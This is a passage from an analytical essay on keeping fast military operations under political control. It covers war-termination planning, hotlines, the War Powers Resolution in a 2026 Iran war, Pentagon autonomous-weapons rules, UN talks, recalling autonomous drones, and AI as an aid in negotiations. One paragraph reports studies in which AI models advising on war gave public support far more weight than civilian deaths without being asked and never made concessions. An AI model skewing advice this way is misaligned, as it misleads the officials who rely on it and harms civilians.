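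Speed could affect a ceasefire in opposite ways. A quick, one-sided campaign may show clearly which side is stronger, as India's did in East Pakistan. But if outsiders stop a war in its first days, when each side can still blame bad luck, both may expect to do better next time. Soviet vetoes prevented such an early ceasefire until India's army had reached Dhaka.

Neither ceasefire study compares fast campaigns with slow ones, so applying their findings to speed is an inference. A direct test would record how long each war took to reach its decisive battle, when the government settled its aims, and when it first sent the enemy terms. It would also need to compare wars with similar aims, because Sullivan's results suggest that the aim influences both how long a war lasts and whether it succeeds.

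## Proposals for keeping fast operations under political control

When an army moves faster than its government can make decisions, the government can settle more questions before the war, slow the fighting while it deliberates, or learn to decide faster. India settled its aims before the 1971 war, with good results. Slowing the fighting has worked less consistently, and using software to decide faster has hardly any track record.

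### Planning the ending before the start

*Every War Must End*, by the American strategist Fred Iklé, first published in 1971, examines how twentieth-century governments got out of their wars and why they found it so hard. According to Arms Control Wonk's 2013 essay of the same title, the book's main point is that leaders who choose war must have both a military and a diplomatic strategy for ending it on favourable terms.

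Before the war, the government that wanted its port back would write down the treaty it means to offer, who could sign for the enemy, and where the army should stop, which in this case is the ridge. It would also list when it must decide again, such as on the tenth day, when the army reaches the ridge, or at any sign that a third country is mobilising. If the ministers could not agree on any of these occasions, the army would hold its ground. This last rule probably matters most, because in Korea the army kept advancing while officials put off their decision.

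Colin Powell credited Iklé's book with shaping his thinking about how to end the Gulf War of 1991. It may have helped him to stop in time, but the talks at Safwan suffered because no one had planned much beyond the ceasefire. In *How Wars End*, Rose (2011) argues that American leaders tend to try to correct the way the last war ended. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this fairly well. It removed the dictator whom the 1991 ceasefire had left in power, and its planners neglected the occupation that the ceasefire had avoided.

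A written plan can also depend largely on events that the government cannot control. In November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor, Japan's leaders adopted a paper on how to end the coming war, which relied on Germany defeating Britain and Americans then losing the will to fight. NSC 81/1, the American policy on Korea, was more practical because it set conditions that officials could check. But officials could relax a condition by telegram without reconsidering the war's aims, and did so on 9 October 1950. A stricter version would let only the president change the conditions and would require a written reason.

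The main objection is that battles create opportunities nobody foresaw. India's plan of October 1971 aimed to take only part of East Pakistan, and an army that had to stop there would not have taken Dhaka. A scheduled decision point largely meets this objection, because the government has to decide again but is free to continue the advance. Gandhi's political aim had not changed, so her ministers could have approved the advance on Dhaka in an afternoon. The decision to unite Korea by force deserved much longer discussion because it changed the political aim of the war.

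### Someone to negotiate with, and a line to reach them

A government can also protect the negotiations by not targeting the few people who could accept terms, or the officers and radio links those people would need to make their troops obey. In 1945 American commanders told bomber crews to avoid the emperor's palace in Tokyo. That August Emperor Hirohito accepted defeat, and Japanese forces across Asia laid down their arms, although some officers in Tokyo had tried to stop his announcement.

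Keeping enemy leaders alive to negotiate can mean sparing the people who started the war and are still directing it. Killing them might make the enemy's resistance collapse, and they may never agree to terms. Before deciding whether to kill them, the attacker needs some idea of who would take over and whether that person would be easier to deal with. When American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in 2026, power passed to his son, who had even less reason to make concessions.

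A negotiator is of little use if messages arrive too late. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a long letter offering a way out. Soviet officials delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow, and it took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter with tougher terms. Partly because the normal route was so slow, Khrushchev used the radio on the last day of the crisis to announce that he would withdraw the missiles.

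The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened at the end of August. It was a teleprinter link, although films often show a red telephone. The link sped up delivery, while the use of written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave each leader time to think before replying.

The hotline had its first serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to help. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

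A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023 the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China declined. Critics also note that an enemy can use talks to stall, although a government can keep fighting while it talks, as Prussia did in 1866. A hotline offers less protection against a flash war, because leaders would have to learn of the fighting before they could send a message. They could still use the hotline afterwards to say that a machine had fired without orders, if the other side was willing to believe them.

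### Legal clocks

The War Powers Resolution is the best-known attempt to put a time limit on a war. The US Congress passed it in 1973 in response to the Vietnam War, as the Miami Herald recounts. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and must end the war within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the president can extend this by 30 days by certifying an "unavoidable military necessity". The law protects Congress's part in setting aims. On paper, it also changes the default, so that a war must end if Congress does nothing.

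Presidents have found ways around the War Powers Resolution deadline. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 lasted 78 days, and Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised it by funding the campaign. In 2011 Barack Obama's lawyers argued that the American part in the air campaign over Libya did not amount to hostilities. Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026) calls the deadline a "toothless milestone".

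Trump reported the attack on Iran on 2 March 2026, according to ABC News (2026), so the 60-day limit expired on 1 May. American forces struck 13,000 targets and stopped on 8 April, more than three weeks before the deadline. The limit, written with Vietnam in mind, is too slow for this kind of war because a modern air force can finish a campaign before Congress has to vote.

The administration then invoked the ceasefire, which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pointed out to senators was in force on 30 April. According to News From The States, officials maintained that hostilities had ended in early April, though the American navy was still blockading Iran. When the bombing resumed in July, Trump argued that leaving the ceasefire had started a new 60-day clock. Common Dreams reported that Democrats and legal experts disagreed, saying the clock generally runs from the first strike until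 military action ends. If Trump were right, a president could avoid the 60-day limit by calling a truce after 59 days and then resuming the fighting.

Congress turned against the war gradually. In March the House voted 219 to 212 to block a resolution against it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and in April a similar resolution failed in the Senate by 52 to 47. On 19 May the Senate voted 50 to 47 to bring a resolution out of committee, which PolitiFact describes as a procedural step. The House passed its own resolution on 3 June. It backed another on 23 July, but the Senate blocked a similar measure hours later (Zengerle, 2026, *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*).

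None of these votes could easily bind Trump. The Senate's version was a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. In June the House used a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling leaves the force of such measures in doubt. The House resolution's sponsor, the Democrat Gregory Meeks, insisted that it was binding. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, argues that such resolutions may lack the force of law and still have legal effects. Trump did pause the bombing the day after the July votes, but the reported reasons were military and diplomatic.

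Opponents of legal clocks say the enemy can learn from a published deadline how long to hold out. This objection is weaker because presidents don't obey the deadline. Congress can also remove it at any time by authorising the war, which would probably discourage the enemy more than a president fighting alone. Congress may have more control through funding. Meeks noted in April that the White House would soon have to ask Congress for more money, which needs majority approval. But the Pentagon can fight for some time on funds it already has, so funding limits, like deadlines, work better against long wars than short ones.

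### Rules on human judgment

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. These weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, and must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that cannot finish within those limits must break off the attack or get further input from its operator.

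Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases under an operator's supervision don't need the review, and the directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines. These exemptions leave gaps, because a flash war could begin with a ship's automatic defences or in cyberspace.

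The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot, although many people assume it does. The earlier version had no such requirement, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the 2023 revision did not add one. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not define "appropriate" judgment or specify who decides what is appropriate. The directive also does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats defended the vagueness at the UN in 2016, saying that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. This flexibility is reasonable for an engineer designing both a missile interceptor and an attack drone, but it gives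 a legislature very little to enforce.

The directive's bigger limitation for political control is that it deals with single engagements. Operators could use excellent judgment on every target even if nobody had reconsidered the campaign's aim for a month.

The rules may also change quickly. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep people in authority over lethal force. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive by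 itself.

### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, and the UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described the November 2026 meeting in Geneva as a chance to agree on the basis for a treaty. The meeting ended with a promise to develop rules by 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 128 countries would keep talking because Russia had blocked formal negotiations. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained that the military powers had created many obstacles.

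The governments took 13 years to agree to work out rules and have allowed two more years to do it, during which developers will keep developing weapons.

Even a strict treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from a drone's shape whether it waits for permission to fire. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, although its operators must approve each target. A change of procedure, or perhaps of software, could remove that step overnight. A country that kept its own operators in charge would have to worry that its enemy had not, and in RAND's wargame the side that delegated more set the pace. The best reply is that some limits help a country whatever its enemy does, such as those that keep its own ships from starting a war by accident.

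### Recalling machines for a ceasefire

A ceasefire order has to travel from the leaders through headquarters to each unit, and then to any weapon already in the air. The last step may be impossible. Armies build drones that can find targets without a radio link because the enemy jams radio signals, but these drones may also be unable to receive a recall. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as an autonomous drone of this kind. An earlier example is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radar signals and dates from the early 1990s.

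Let *d* be the time an order takes to reach the last unit, and *e* the longest time a weapon can search for targets after launch. A unit might launch just before the order arrives, so attacks could continue for up to *d* + *e* after leaders issue the order. If orders take three hours to arrive and a drone can fly for six, leaders should issue the order at least nine hours before the ceasefire begins to avoid violations.

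The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, set later deadlines for more distant seas because news of peace took longer to reach ships there. Each side had to return anything it captured off most of the North American coast more than 12 days after ratification. In the most distant waters, the limit was 120 days. A modern ceasefire could likewise list any weapons that cannot be recalled, the area each is searching, and the hour it will stop. The enemy would then have less reason to treat a late attack as bad faith.

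Weapons can also disarm themselves after a set time. A Hague convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Drones could carry a similar timer. The American directive already sets limits on time and area, but these are meant to prevent unintended attacks, and the directive exempts mines. Mines are the harder case because *e* can be months or years, as Iran may have found in the Strait of Hormuz.

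Commanders may object that an enemy could try to imitate any stop signal. A timer avoids this problem because it needs no signal and its internal clock is hard to jam, but some drones will shut down just before they would have found a target. Making weapons stop whenever they lose contact would be more dangerous for their owner, since the enemy could disarm them by jamming.

### AI for the political side

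If software can prepare a target list in minutes, it might also help a cabinet prepare negotiating terms. A language model can translate an offer, compare it with earlier drafts and find points where the two sides have accepted different things. In April 2026 the parties to the ceasefire with Iran disagreed within hours about whether it covered Lebanon. A careful reader could have found that gap in the texts, but software could check every draft for such gaps.

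An older precedent comes from the 1995 talks in Dayton, Ohio, that ended the Bosnian war, where American officials used a three-dimensional terrain program to discuss the map. Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president, had offered a narrow corridor to the town of Goražde. He accepted a wider one after seeing on the program that mountains were in the way. The negotiators used the software to settle a question of fact and did the bargaining themselves.

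AI is likely to save less time when a decision depends on what people want. An ally has to consult its parliament, and legislators may need to hear from their voters. Fearon and Jin also doubted that wars usually continue because offers are slow. If they are right, drafting offers faster would have a limited effect on how long wars last.

Advice about whether to fight is riskier. Chupilkin's model gave public support far more weight than civilian deaths without anyone asking it to, and the models in Payne's nuclear crises never made a concession. Current models are much more capable but can still have biases that a minister has not noticed. Ministers could write down their own priorities first, put the same question to several models, and ask each one to argue against the course the ministers favour. This would take longer than accepting the first answer, so a cabinet under pressure might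 skip it. The case for using AI is therefore stronger for drafting and checking than for choosing aims, at least until someone tests it in negotiations where the outcome matters.

### What a pause costs

Any proposal that slows a war down may give the enemy time to recover. Clausewitz thought that every pause helps the defender. General Bolte feared that a pause at the 38th parallel in 1950 would help the enemy recover, and Iran could threaten ships again within weeks of the American pause in July 2026. A longer war also means more deaths, so a government that pauses risks lives as well as its aims.

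Whether a pause for review is worthwhile depends on how well ministers use the time. To take invented numbers, suppose victory is worth 100 to the government, and a three-day pause would reduce its chance of winning from 90 to 85 per cent, an expected loss of 5. Suppose also that widening the war carries a one-in-five chance of bringing in another great power, at a loss of 200. If a review would catch that danger half the time, the pause prevents an expected loss of 20 and is well worth having. If the review would catch it only one time in ten, the pause prevents an expected loss of 4 and is a mistake. American officials had several days to think about Zhou Enlai's warning and used them to find reasons to dismiss it.

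Slowing the few decisions that change a war's aims or scope is much easier to defend than slowing every engagement. A ship's crew cannot wait for cabinet approval while a missile approaches, and a mobile launcher will not stay in place during a review. But between 27 September and 24 October 1950, only about four American decisions changed the scope of the Korean War: to enter the north, to take up the UN's aim of a unified country, to fight on if Chinese units appeared, and to send non-Korean troops to the border. Reviewing each for two days would have added about a week, and the divisions that were to cross the 38th parallel spent roughly that long waiting for supplies.

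During such a review, the army can keep defending itself, bringing up fuel and striking targets within its existing limits. But if the decision is whether to pursue a beaten enemy, the chance may be gone by morning. A government can reduce this risk by deciding before the war whether pursuit serves its aim.

The rule also depends on somebody recognising which decisions are political, and it would probably fail there. In Baghdad in 2003, whether to stay in the government district overnight looked like a question for a brigade commander. The strike that killed Khamenei was one entry on a list of more than a thousand. A cabinet could decide in advance which actions need political approval, such as crossing a border, attacking the enemy's leaders or power stations, or demanding a new government. Targeting software could then hold back any proposed strike of these kinds until a minister approved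 it, while the rest went ahead at full speed.
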